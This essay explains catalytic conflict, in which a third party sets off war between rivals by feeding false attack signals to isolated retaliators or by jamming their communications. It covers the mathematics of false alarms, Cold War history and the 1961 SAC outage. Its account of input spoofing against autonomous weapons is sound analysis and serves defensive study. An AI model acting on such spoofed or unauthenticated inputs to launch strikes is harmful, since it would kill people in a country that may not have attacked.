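# Catalytic conflict: how a third party could trigger isolated AI retaliators with forged attack signals or cut communications

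## What catalytic conflict is, and what an isolated retaliator has to decide

A catalytic conflict is one that a third party deliberately sets off between two rivals. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances and remains unchanged. James Johnson, a scholar of military technology writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, traces the idea to the Cold War fear that a small or new nuclear power would push the United States and the Soviet Union into war. That war never came, but Johnson thinks the idea deserves a second look because a third party today might be able to start a war without a nuclear weapon of its own, by corrupting the information one rival uses to judge whether it is under attack.

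Suppose two states, A and B, are hostile, and a third party, C, would profit from a war between them. A fears that B could wipe out A's leadership in a first strike, so it has placed copies of an AI system at several remote sites and authorized each one to strike back at B. The link between one copy and A's government goes dead, and a few minutes later the copy's sensors register what look like missiles rising from B's territory. B has not attacked. C jammed the link and fed the sensors false data. The copy cannot contact anyone to check. It has to decide whether to strike B, which may not have attacked, or hold back during what may be the attack A built it to answer.

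The copy in this story is an isolated retaliator, meaning a person, machine or AI copy that has authority to retaliate but cannot reach its principal. The principal is the government, organisation or coordinating AI that the retaliator acts for, in this case A's government. A submarine captain who is out of radio contact and has standing orders for that case is also an isolated retaliator, so nuclear history is relevant here. A retaliator's trigger is the condition or set of conditions on which it acts. One possible condition is the loss of a heartbeat, a regular message whose arrival shows that the sender is still working and in contact.

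C could also have fired a real missile from a ship off B's coast. That would be a false flag, an attack disguised as someone else's, and the copy would have to work out who carried it out, a problem known as attribution. Authentication is narrower and means checking that a message came from its stated source and that nobody altered it. C could also have struck both rivals and led each to blame the other, which Johnson describes as a "double-sided" catalytic attack.

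### What is publicly known today

Nobody has publicly identified an AI force like A's. In the nuclear field, most of the public record suggests a limited role for AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes US early-warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They also note that in November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

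The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of them for nuclear decision-making. The commentary argues that no government is ever likely to delegate a launch, since no political leader would hand over the most important decision of a lifetime. That argument is persuasive for a leader who is alive and in contact, but it is weaker for an isolated retaliator, because a leader who would never share the decision may still want something to make it if the whole leadership dies. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system for that contingency. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Perimeter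 would pass launch authority to a lower-level official if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the high leadership. They mention two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs such a system too.

Schwartz and Horowitz also found a reason governments might be tempted to automate. In a survey experiment, they gave British members of parliament and the general public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with nuclear attack if they intervene. When Russia automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. The experiment tested a threat made in support of an invasion, and a threat to retaliate is more believable to begin with. Still, the result suggests that automating a threat can make it more effective without the weapons being used.

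Rules for conventional weapons allow more autonomy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) permits autonomous weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attack are exempt from that review. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets for themselves when communications fail, whereas A's copy gains its authority when it loses contact.

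It is uncertain how long the current rules will last. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department's definitions need an update and notes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. No updated text appears to be public. US senator Gallego (2026) asked the secretary how the department would manage the risks if a revision curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate committee stressed human responsibility but, in the same bill, urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). On 2 December 2026, Vincent (2026) reported on the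 department's preparations for an autonomous warfare command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The word "major" means the agreement does not cover smaller actions, and a catalytic attacker would be hoping for a small action against the wrong country.

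The AI case is therefore an extrapolation. People in isolated posts have had the authority to retaliate, engineers have built machines that pass that authority along, and AI agents now act on unverified inputs in civilian work. No publicly known system yet combines all three.

### What a retaliator has to go on

Once it has lost contact, a retaliator can act on four inputs: sensor readings, statements by the rival, orders from its principal, and silence.

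Sensor readings are the most direct evidence of an attack. They include radar tracks, infrared images of rocket plumes, seismic shocks and the traces of an intruder in a computer network. Most physical signals carry no cryptographic signature, so a retaliator cannot authenticate them the way it can authenticate a signed message. Sensors also malfunction, and Agahi notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context. An isolated copy has that context only up to the time its link went down.

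Statements by the rival include ultimatums, claims of responsibility and denials. Johnson recalls that in 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Even a statement that B really made may be a bluff or a lie, and the copy would hear a denial from B whether B was innocent or guilty.

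Orders from the principal are the easiest input to protect, since A can encrypt them and give each copy the means to check them. But the normal channel is down by assumption, so each copy has only whatever A stored in advance and anything that gets through on a backup channel. C would want to send a forged order to strike over that channel, while a B that really had attacked would want to send a forged order to stand down.

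Silence differs from the other signs of attack because the retaliator receives nothing. A missing heartbeat signal is equally consistent with a destroyed capital, a cut cable, a solar storm, a botched software update or a jammer.

### Faking a signal and faking a silence

There are two ways to mislead a retaliator through these inputs. Presence spoofing produces a signal of an event that has not happened. Absence spoofing suppresses a signal so that its absence misleads the receiver.

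Patell and Guest drew this distinction in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a February 2026 study of how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They drew it for two speculative devices, the active shield and automatic degradation. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. An enemy who wants to keep it locked has to hide the signs of a real attack, which is absence spoofing. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of a country's own key assets if that country struck first. To trigger it wrongly, someone has to fabricate evidence of a first strike, which is presence spoofing.

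Patell and Guest also compare the difficulty of the two. Absence spoofing often amounts to jamming, which may be easier than fabricating a valid, authenticated message. But with physical sensors, such as radars or seismometers, it may be easier to create something false to detect than to suppress every trace of a real event.

They do not consider a retaliator that fires when it stops receiving a heartbeat signal, but their reasoning applies to it too. Jamming a shield at worst leaves the weapon locked when its owner needs it, whereas jamming this retaliator's heartbeat sets the weapon off. C can do this without codes, a forged radar track or any knowledge of how A writes its orders. Stronger encryption of the heartbeat does not help, because it stops C from imitating A's government but not from jamming the signal. The jamming usually also blocks the channel A would have used to explain that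 all was well.

A can make the retaliator harder for C to trigger by requiring two conditions together, such as silence and a sensor detection. C then has to both jam the link and fool the sensors. But each condition A adds also gives a real attacker, B, another way to prevent retaliation. B could hide its attack from the sensors or, if it had stolen A's codes, keep sending a false heartbeat after the government was gone.

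### How sure is sure enough

How much certainty a retaliator needs depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the retaliator has to go on, that a real attack took place and that the accused rival carried it out. Let *b* be the worth of just retaliation and *c* the cost of wrongful retaliation, both compared with holding fire. (The small letters are quantities and have nothing to do with the states B and C.) Retaliation then has an expected value of

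*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

and it beats holding fire only when that figure is above zero. Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If wrongful retaliation does nine times as much harm as just retaliation does good, the threshold is 90%. If it does ninety-nine times as much harm, the threshold is 99%.

A single alarm falls far short of that, even from a good sensor. Suppose a real attack occurs in 1 of every 10,000 watches, and the sensor catches 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet watches. Over ten million watches, the sensor would catch 950 of 1,000 real attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms on the 9,999,000 quiet watches. Only about 8.7% of the roughly 10,950 alarms would be real. The sensor is rarely wrong on any one watch, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by more than ten to one.

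If there is also a 1% chance on any quiet watch that someone forges the alarm, the same ten million watches produce about 100,000 more false alarms. The share of alarms that are real then drops to about 0.9%, even though the sensor is as good as before. The table extends the example to a second sensor of the same quality, and to a crisis in which the prior chance of attack has risen to 1 in 100.

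| What the retaliator has | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm, no forger | 8.7% |
| One alarm, 1% chance of forgery | 0.9% |
| Two independent alarms, no forger | 98.9% |
| Two alarms, 1% chance of a forger who can fool one particular sensor | 89% |
| Two alarms, 1% chance of a forger who can fool both together | 0.9% |
| One alarm in a crisis, no forger | 90.6% |
| One alarm in a crisis, 1% chance of forgery | 47% |

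A second sensor helps a great deal in catching accidental false alarms, but it gives almost no protection against a forger who can fool both sensors. Asking a second copy of the same AI system has the same limitation, because copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, and forged signals that mislead one will probably mislead the rest.

C would choose to act in a crisis, as the crisis rows show. With a prior of 1 in 100, a single alarm puts a retaliator that ignores the possibility of forgery just over the 90% line. A retaliator that allows for a 1% chance of forgery stays well below it, but 1% may be too low for a crisis, when a forger has the most to gain. Johnson similarly argues that human leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst of the other side and take less care over attribution.

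Silence is no better evidence of an attack than an alarm that may be forged. Suppose a real attack would always cut the link, and faults or jamming cut it on 1% of watches without an attack. Silence alone would then raise the probability of a real attack from the prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1%.

The rule assumes that the retaliator must act now or never, but it may not have to. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying and answering a nuclear strike at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and says that hypersonic weapons cut it to under ten. The short window matters most to people who fear losing their weapons before they can use them. A retaliator that A has hidden well enough to survive the first strike can wait for better evidence, which will often help it more than any analysis it could do in the first ten minutes.

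The other assumption is that *b* has a settled value. A retaliatory threat is useful largely because it can prevent an attack, and it can no longer do that once the attack has come. A retaliator that counted only what it could still achieve might put *b* very low and hold fire in almost every case. Its principal wants the threat to be believed, and so has reason to set a lower threshold in advance than anyone would choose during an apparent attack. The lower threshold may strengthen A's deterrence, but it also makes it easier for C to trigger retaliation.

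### Three questions behind one probability

The probability *p* combines three questions that have different answers and need different evidence: whether the message came from its stated source, whether the event happened, and who caused it.

Authentication can confirm where a report came from, but not whether it is true. Johnson notes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack. A false report like that can come from a real station over a proper channel, just as a mistaken radar reading can carry a valid signature.

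Evidence of an attack can be overwhelming and still not show who launched it. If C fires the missile from a ship off B's coast, the crater is real and all of A's sensors will confirm it. To compare *p* with the threshold, the retaliator has to multiply the probability that an attack took place by the probability that B was behind any such attack. If these are 97% and 90%, *p* is about 87%, which is below the 90% threshold even though both figures are high. Better radar would barely help. Even certainty about the explosion would raise *p* only to 90%, because the remaining doubt is about whether B was responsible.

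Silence is poor evidence on all three counts. It has no sender to authenticate, it shows only that a link was lost, and it does not indicate whether B, C or a broken cable was responsible.

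## The Cold War fear that a third country would start a nuclear war

By the end of the 1950s, Western strategists expected nuclear weapons to spread well beyond the first few countries that had them. One worry was that a new nuclear power might use a bomb to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1959 Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian political scientist, wrote a memorandum on the subject, *The Rationale of Catalytic War*, for Princeton's Center of International Studies. The title raises the question of what a country could gain by starting a war between two powers that could each destroy it. Kobe (1962) brought the subject into academic journals with *A theory of catalytic war*.

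Novelists imagined such a war before analysts did. The economist Thomas Schelling complained that they had been more explicit than the analysts about how a nuclear war might begin. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, went through some of their plots, including that of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, Cairo sends bombs to Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Somebody had to decide within minutes, and the survivors in Australia suspect that he made the wrong decision.

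### The ambitious and the desperate

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, discussed catalytic war in his book *On Thermonuclear War* and in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. The essay listed five ways a war could start, in what he guessed was their order from most to least probable: accident, commitments that neither side would back down from, deliberate calculation, escalation from a smaller conflict, and catalytic war. Kahn thought even an accidental war improbable. He said it would be hard to convince him that the chance was more than 1 in 10 a year, though even 1 in 100 would be unsatisfactory.

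Kahn described two kinds of country that might try to start such a war. An ambitious country, ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world, would hope to move up two places by getting the top two to destroy each other. A desperate country would have a problem that only a bigger war could solve. His example was a hypothetical India that was losing a war to China and wanted the United States to strike China and Russia. He thought a desperate country was much more likely to try than an ambitious one.

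A simple calculation shows why. Let *q* be the chance that C's provocation starts the war, and *g* what C would gain from that war. Let *r* be the chance that A or B finds C out, and *L* what C would then lose, compared with having done nothing. The attempt pays only if

*q* × *g* > *r* × *L*

An ambitious country has a great deal to lose. If discovery would make it lose twenty times what it hopes to gain, and the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is twice the hoped-for gain, so even a provocation certain to succeed would not be worth trying. A country on the edge of defeat may lose most of what it has anyway. If its loss from discovery would be only half of what it hopes to gain, then at the same 10% chance of discovery, a provocation with more than a 5% chance of success is worth trying.

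Kahn also gave a different kind of example, in which a hard-pressed China tells the Russians that it will strike the United States the next day and that they might as well join in, because the Americans will hit them regardless. He suggested widening the definition to include any method by which a country draws larger ones into a conflict. By that standard he counted the First World War, which he said Serbia and Austria had set off. But an ally drags in its patron through treaties, prestige and fear of abandonment, and nobody need be mistaken about who attacked whom. Only an anonymous or disguised attack works by creating a false belief about who launched it, and an isolated retaliator would have to test that belief for itself.

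### One bomb of unknown origin

John B. Cary, a retired US Air Force major general, examined the anonymous attack in *Military Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability* (1962), a study for the Department of Defense. He wrote it two years before China's first nuclear test, working from an estimate that China would have about twelve 20-kiloton bombs by the end of 1964. Burns may have contributed to the same research project, since Cary credits its paper on Australasia to an Arthur Burns.

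Under the heading "General War Through CPR Catalytic Action" (CPR stood for the Chinese People's Republic), Cary considered whether China might secretly set off one or more nuclear weapons inside the United States or the Soviet Union. He wrote that its leaders might be tempted if they believed the two countries would then destroy each other and leave China relatively undamaged. He thought the plan could work because, unless the victim could immediately tell the bomb was one of its own, even one explosion "could and today probably would result in a thermonuclear exchange".

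Cary gave three reasons. First, tension was high. Second, each superpower's only dangerous nuclear enemy was the other, so neither had anyone else to suspect. Third, each side's strike forces were vulnerable, so it had to be able to react on a hair trigger, even if it had fitted safeguards.

He expected the danger to fade as China and others built arsenals. A superpower attacking the other would be extremely foolish to do so on the small scale that China could manage in secret, so once other countries could have planted the bomb, a small attack would hardly look like the work of the main rival. By this argument, the spread of nuclear weapons adds countries that could attempt a provocation, but it also gives the victim a reason to doubt that its rival was responsible.

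Cary did not want to rely on that doubt, so he recommended that the United States assure China that it was on the target list for any thermonuclear exchange, and keep a force in the Pacific that was visibly able to carry out the threat during a war with the Soviet Union. This makes *g* negative in the calculation above, because a superpower war that China provoked would destroy China too, even if the United States never learned who had planted the bomb. The drawback is that China would be a target even in a war it had no part in starting. The threat also does little to deter a group without territory, or a country that nobody had thought to put on the list.

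The idea came up again almost twenty years later, in a study of nuclear policy toward China that the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, completed in February 1981. *Defense Nuclear Agency* (2000), by the Nautilus Institute, summarises the study. To work out which targets in China the United States should plan to hit, the agency's researchers invented three scenarios for a nuclear confrontation, one of which they named "Catalytic War". In it, China's political or military situation is getting worse, and its leaders decide that their best option is to try to provoke a US–Soviet nuclear exchange, despite the risks. This is Kahn's desperate country rather than his ambitious one. By then China was no longer a Soviet ally, and the researchers assumed that its relations with one of the superpowers were worsening. The scenarios had no official standing. They show that analysts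 working for the department still considered the idea worth planning around, but not how likely anyone thought it was.

### Why many strategists thought it unlikely

Kahn had two objections to the ambitious version. Starting the war would be so risky for the third country that he found it hard to believe any government would try it. More important, in his view, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably build systems that reacted slowly, "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war. A third party would then find it much harder to start one than people imagined, though he did not call it impossible.

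Kahn and Cary disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Kahn was predicting cautious systems that the superpowers had not finished building, while Cary was describing forces that still had to react quickly in 1962. Both thought the outcome depended on how the superpowers built their forces as well as on how cleverly the third party hid its role.

"Accidents can trigger decisions", Schelling wrote, but it takes a decision to start a war, and he applied the same point to mischief. He concluded that governments had to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. He thought the main source of danger was the advantage of striking first. A country that gains nothing by firing an hour sooner than its enemy and loses nothing by firing an hour later can wait for better evidence. That would take away most of a provocateur's power, even if nobody caught the provocateur.

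In 1985 Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND, wrote a chapter on catalytic war for *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*. Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye of Harvard edited the book. Mann (1987) noted in his review, *Hawks, Doves And Owls*, that they added owls to the usual hawks and doves. Hawks fear that weakness will tempt an enemy, doves fear that threats will provoke one, and owls fear that leaders will lose control of events. Catalytic war belongs among the owls' fears because neither of the countries that end up fighting set out to start the war.

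These writers offered three main reassurances: a small strike does not look like a full attack, the culprit risks discovery, and leaders can wait and talk. All three rest on assumptions about the people deciding, and some of those assumptions fail for a retaliator that has lost contact.

**A small strike does not look like a full attack.** Suppose a nuclear explosion destroys one of A's bases, and A's analysts initially think B is 100 times more likely than C to have caused it. They also think that B would open a war with a single isolated blast only once in 1,000 attacks, whereas any attack by C would be a single blast because C has only one bomb. The odds then shift from 100 to 1 in favour of B being responsible to 10 to 1 against, a probability of about 9%. Cary's argument works very well for people who can see that the rest of the country is intact.

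An isolated copy of A's AI system may not be able to tell whether A has lost one base or five hundred. It detects the explosion and loses its link, which is much the same as what it would observe whether B had launched a full attack or C had set off one bomb and cut the line. The copy therefore can't use the size of the attack to choose between them. The odds stay at 100 to 1, or 99% for B, which is well above the 90% threshold in the earlier example, so the copy would wrongly blame B if C had set off the bomb.

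None of this requires a human. If A gave the copy seismometers that could detect large explosions at a distance, the copy could count the blasts and recover much of the information it lost with the link. But counting helps only if C has to use real weapons. With one bomb, C can cause only one real explosion, whereas an attacker who has broken into a warning system can make it show five hundred missiles as easily as one. Cary's reassurance rested on the small size of China's arsenal, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can forge signals without having any weapons.

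**The culprit risks discovery.** C's fear of being found out would restrain it whether a human or a machine controlled the weapons. But that fear depends on somebody surviving to investigate. After a full exchange between superpowers, C might expect few investigators to be left and little power to punish anyone. After a small automated clash between A and B, both governments would survive and have a strong motive to find out who had tricked them. C might therefore have more to fear after a limited strike than after the all-out war that Kahn had in mind. The copy would still have to decide without the evidence against C, which would probably take weeks to gather.

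**Leaders can wait and talk.** These are separate protections, and isolation removes only the second. A well-hidden machine can wait as long as a president could, unless A has told it to fire at the first alarm, and it can use the time to look for signs of a continuing attack. But it cannot ask its government what happened, hear B's account, or learn that investigators have traced the bomb to C.

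Human leaders might attack rather than wait even when they can communicate. Kahn imagined an American submarine launching missiles at the United States by accident. Even if its captain warned Washington before they landed, the Soviets might see the explosions and conclude that the Americans were about to blame them and strike back. American leaders would know that the Soviet Union was innocent but not what Moscow was thinking, and they might consider it safer to attack than to spend precious minutes explaining. Kahn proposed that the two sides make communication easier and "make waiting safe".

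### What Washington and Moscow did

The two governments first tried to speed up their communication. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between them had sometimes taken hours to arrive. In a memorandum signed on 20 June 1963, they agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which became known as the hotline. It carried text over teleprinters and did not use the red telephone shown in films.

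A catalytic plan can fail if its two victims compare what they know, and the hotline lets them do so, although neither government built it specifically to counter third parties. A bare denial does little to persuade the other side, but a government can also use the link to explain what its forces are doing, offer to hold back bombers that the other side can watch, or report that something has hit it too.

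The Soviet Union went further in 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where the superpowers were negotiating limits on missiles and missile defences. According to a cable of 30 April from Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, his Soviet counterpart Vladimir Semenov wanted measures against accidental and unauthorized launches, and measures to make war less likely "through provocative attack by a third party". Semenov's only concrete example was a geographic limit on patrols by ballistic missile submarines. The editors of the State Department's records quote the cable in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*.

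Soviet anxiety about China is the most likely explanation. Fighting had broken out on the Sino-Soviet border in 1969, and documents collected by the National Security Archive (2001) record Moscow's worry about China's nuclear potential. Richard Nixon also seems to have thought the Soviets were concerned about China. In June 1970 his adviser Henry Kissinger reported that they wanted a limited agreement that would allow missile defences only against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside that sentence, according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. His note was about missile defence, so it is only indirect evidence of how he read the other proposal, which concerned provocation.

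That summer Semenov handed Smith a note at a concert in Vienna. Kissinger discussed it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in July. According to the official record of their meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger said the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance between the two countries against any country that had engaged in provocative acts. Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording and that he had had doubts about it himself, fearing that people would read too much into it. He said his government wanted an agreement on provocative attack but would not insist on that clause.

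Kissinger did not expect much difficulty over technical arrangements for the two countries to notify each other. He expected more difficulty with the political implications, because some of the proposed cooperation would significantly change the international order that had existed since the Second World War. He told Dobrynin that a matter of such political importance should be handled at a higher level than SALT.

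A promise of joint action would have been a strong deterrent. C would have had to expect retaliation from two superpowers instead of one, which would have raised *L*, and each superpower would always have had a reason to ask whether someone else was to blame. But the two would first have had to agree on who the provocateur was. Either could also have used the promise as a pretext to pursue its own quarrel, and Moscow had just fought China on their border.

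The technical part survived in an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, which the two governments signed on 30 September 1971 along with another to improve the hotline. The accidents agreement obliges each side to notify the other at once of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war between them. Each side must also tell the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not create an alliance against third parties.

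The warning clause covers both ways of misleading a retaliator. Unidentified objects on a radar screen may come from presence spoofing, and interference with communications may be absence spoofing. Neither side has to know who is responsible before using the hotline, which makes the clause more practical than an alliance against a named culprit. But the clause only requires the governments to warn each other. If C's jamming has cut off A's copies, A can tell B about the interference but can't tell the copies.

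The superpowers were less thorough about making it safe to wait before retaliating. At the talks in May 1970, Smith quoted the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who had called launching missiles on warning of an attack a very dangerous strategy. Smith said he would welcome a similar Soviet statement, and Semenov thanked him for clarifying the American position. If a country plans to launch on warning, a third party can start a catalytic war by giving it a false warning.

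### Johnson's case for reviving the idea

By the time James Johnson revisited catalytic war, many scholars considered it unworkable. *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) responds that digital deception is fast becoming an alternative to acquiring a bomb. Kahn's ambitious country needed nuclear weapons, or at least a large enough capability to frighten a superpower, whereas Johnson's third party may be a group with no territory for Cary's Pacific force to target.

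Writing for the Modern War Institute, Johnson says crises are harder to manage than they used to be because leaders have more information than they can check, command systems are more automated, and false material spreads quickly. He thinks these conditions could reinforce one another, for instance when operators trust an automated system too much to notice that someone has fed it false data. In one of his fictional scenarios, a third party floods social media with fake evidence that a state is moving its mobile missile launchers. In another, hackers feed one state's AI-assisted intelligence systems a deepfake video of its rival's commanders plotting a first strike.

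His double-sided attack, in which A and B each blame the other for what C has done, is the hardest for the victims to see through. In an ordinary false-flag attack, C attacks only A, and B's behaviour helps show that B is innocent. Its forces are calm, its leaders seem surprised, and it has every reason to help. In the double-sided version, B is alarmed too. It puts its forces on alert and accuses A, which is what A would expect of a country that had just attacked. B draws the same conclusion from A's reaction. C can thus deliberately start a spiral similar to the one Kahn had described in 1960, in which an accident leads each side to read the other's precautions as preparations to attack.

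The same design also gives A and B an unusually good way to discover C's role. If they share information and find that similar attacks hit them both at almost the same time, a third party becomes a much more plausible explanation. Johnson acknowledges that a state might defuse the fake launcher story by giving its rival assurances through diplomatic channels. Both remedies require the two sides to talk before they shoot, which an isolated copy cannot do. It has evidence of the attack on A and perhaps of B's mobilization, but not of the attack on B that would explain the mobilization.

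Johnson's scenarios are invented, and the false reports and deepfakes he cites did not start a war. Those real cases show that people can plant a convincing falsehood, but his scenarios also require a government to respond with nuclear weapons before anyone exposes it. Researchers have since used models of misattributed cyberattacks to study that decision more formally.

The most direct reply is that states do not let machines make nuclear decisions. The AI Frontiers commentator adds two technical reasons for this to the legal and political ones. An AI system trusted with these decisions would have to withstand opponents who manipulate its inputs, which has proved very difficult, and it would have no data from real nuclear wars to learn from. The commentator also notes that in China one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, holds operational authority to launch. When a person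 makes the decision, a catalytic attacker would have to fool that person or the staff and systems that advise them.

That is a good answer to the idea that a forged signal could set off a nuclear war without anyone making a decision, but a weaker one to Johnson, because the deception in his scenarios mostly works by misinforming leaders and officers. The commentator shares much of Johnson's worry and points out that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and passed them on. People under time pressure also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. The commentator recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first few days, and the government had time to discard them.

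Keeping a human in the loop also does not ensure that the human can contact anyone else. Johnson lists launch authority delegated in advance, for example to submarine commanders, among the conditions that could make a deception catastrophic. The Soviet Perimeter system likewise left the last step to people. An officer in such a post may be as patient as Schelling wanted, but cannot ask the rival's government whether it has been attacked too.

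## The 1961 communications failure that looked like an attack

Before dawn on 24 November 1961, the headquarters that controlled America's nuclear bombers lost contact with the radars that would have warned it of a Soviet missile attack. It also lost contact with the air defence command that could have explained why. A fault in the telephone network, not an attack, had caused the same loss of contact that absence spoofing aims to create.

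Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran its forces from an underground post near Omaha, Nebraska. Fryklund (1962) gave an early public account of the incident in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the *Washington Star*. At 5 a.m. in Omaha, lights on a signal board showed that something had gone wrong with the radars that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. The officers knew that an enemy might well begin a massive attack by destroying those radars, and missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. They told their commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to reach air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

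The officers could think of two explanations, a Soviet attack or an equipment fault, and neither seemed likely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike, and the Soviet Union had so few weapons that it could only have damaged the United States before being destroyed itself. A fault seemed just as unlikely because SAC had several backup circuits, which in theory couldn't all fail at once.

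Without waiting to find out, Power picked up the red telephone that connected him to every SAC base and ordered the alert bombers to taxi to the runways and be ready to take off, an order he could reverse. Contact returned after a little over four minutes, but SAC let the bombers continue as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after the order, half of its bomber force was ready to take off. Power suspected a signal failure, so he did not alert the president, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *Accidental War* (Goldstein and Miller, 1962).

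SAC had lost its main means of checking whether an attack was under way, but it was not an isolated retaliator, because it could still reach Washington and its own bases. An isolated copy of an AI system would lose both its main means of checking and contact with its principal.

### Where the accounts conflict

Fryklund does not mention an aircraft, but two later accounts say that contact with one ended the alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on a book by Eric Schlosser, a US bomber circling over the radar at Thule, Greenland, made contact with the station, and SAC then called off the alert. Phillips tells much the same story in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, says only that SAC used short-wave radio to establish that there had been no attack.

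The aircraft may have reported at about the same time as the telephone lines came back. Fryklund doesn't mention the bomber, but that is weak evidence against its involvement because his Pentagon sources were withholding details. SAC was also allowed to describe its bomber patrols publicly only as "airborne indoctrination training", according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *SAC Alert Operations*.

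Phillips writes that SAC lost three radar stations, including Fylingdales in England. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radars, shows that Fylingdales did not begin operating until September 1963, so SAC could have lost only two, at Thule and at Clear, Alaska. A former technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base told Phillips that the order first arrived there as the highest level of alert, at which crews were to fly straight to their targets, and that a correction came before any bomber took off. This is one man's memory, and it conflicts with Fryklund's account, in which Power ordered the crews only to get ready.

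The cause is uncertain as well. Phillips blames an overheated motor at a relay station, the Union of Concerned Scientists blames a failed AT&T switch, and Chiles blames a telephone technician's mistake. Chiles places the fault at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. But the accounts agree that the underlying weakness was the routing of circuits meant to back each other up through one place. The Union of Concerned Scientists says AT&T had assured the government that the circuits were separate.

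### Two silences with one cause

The long-distance routes from Thule were separate. According to Air Defense Command, one ran by undersea cable to Newfoundland, then through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador before continuing overland. Both ended in Colorado Springs, at the headquarters of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD). Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues record in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that the Air Force had rejected a plan for also sending the radar data directly to SAC, so SAC received it through NORAD. A break between Colorado Springs and Omaha would therefore cut SAC off from both the radars and NORAD.

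The officers in Omaha took the second dead line as confirmation of the first, and it would have been strong confirmation if the two lines had been independent. Suppose each line fails by accident on 1 watch in 1,000, and a real attack, which cuts both, comes on 1 watch in 10,000. In a million watches, two independent lines would fail together by accident about once, while attacks would cut both about 100 times, so the probability of a real attack after losing both lines would be about 99%. If both lines run through one relay station that fails on 1 watch in 1,000, accidents would cut both about 1,000 times, and the probability of a real attack would fall to about 9%.

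A retaliator with a 90% threshold would hold fire if it knew about the relay station and attack if it did not. Even with perfect sensors and correct arithmetic, it could attack by mistake because a telephone company had misdescribed its wiring. C could exploit knowledge of the relay station. Fryklund reports that SAC kept the incident secret partly to fix the fault before an enemy found a way to exploit it.

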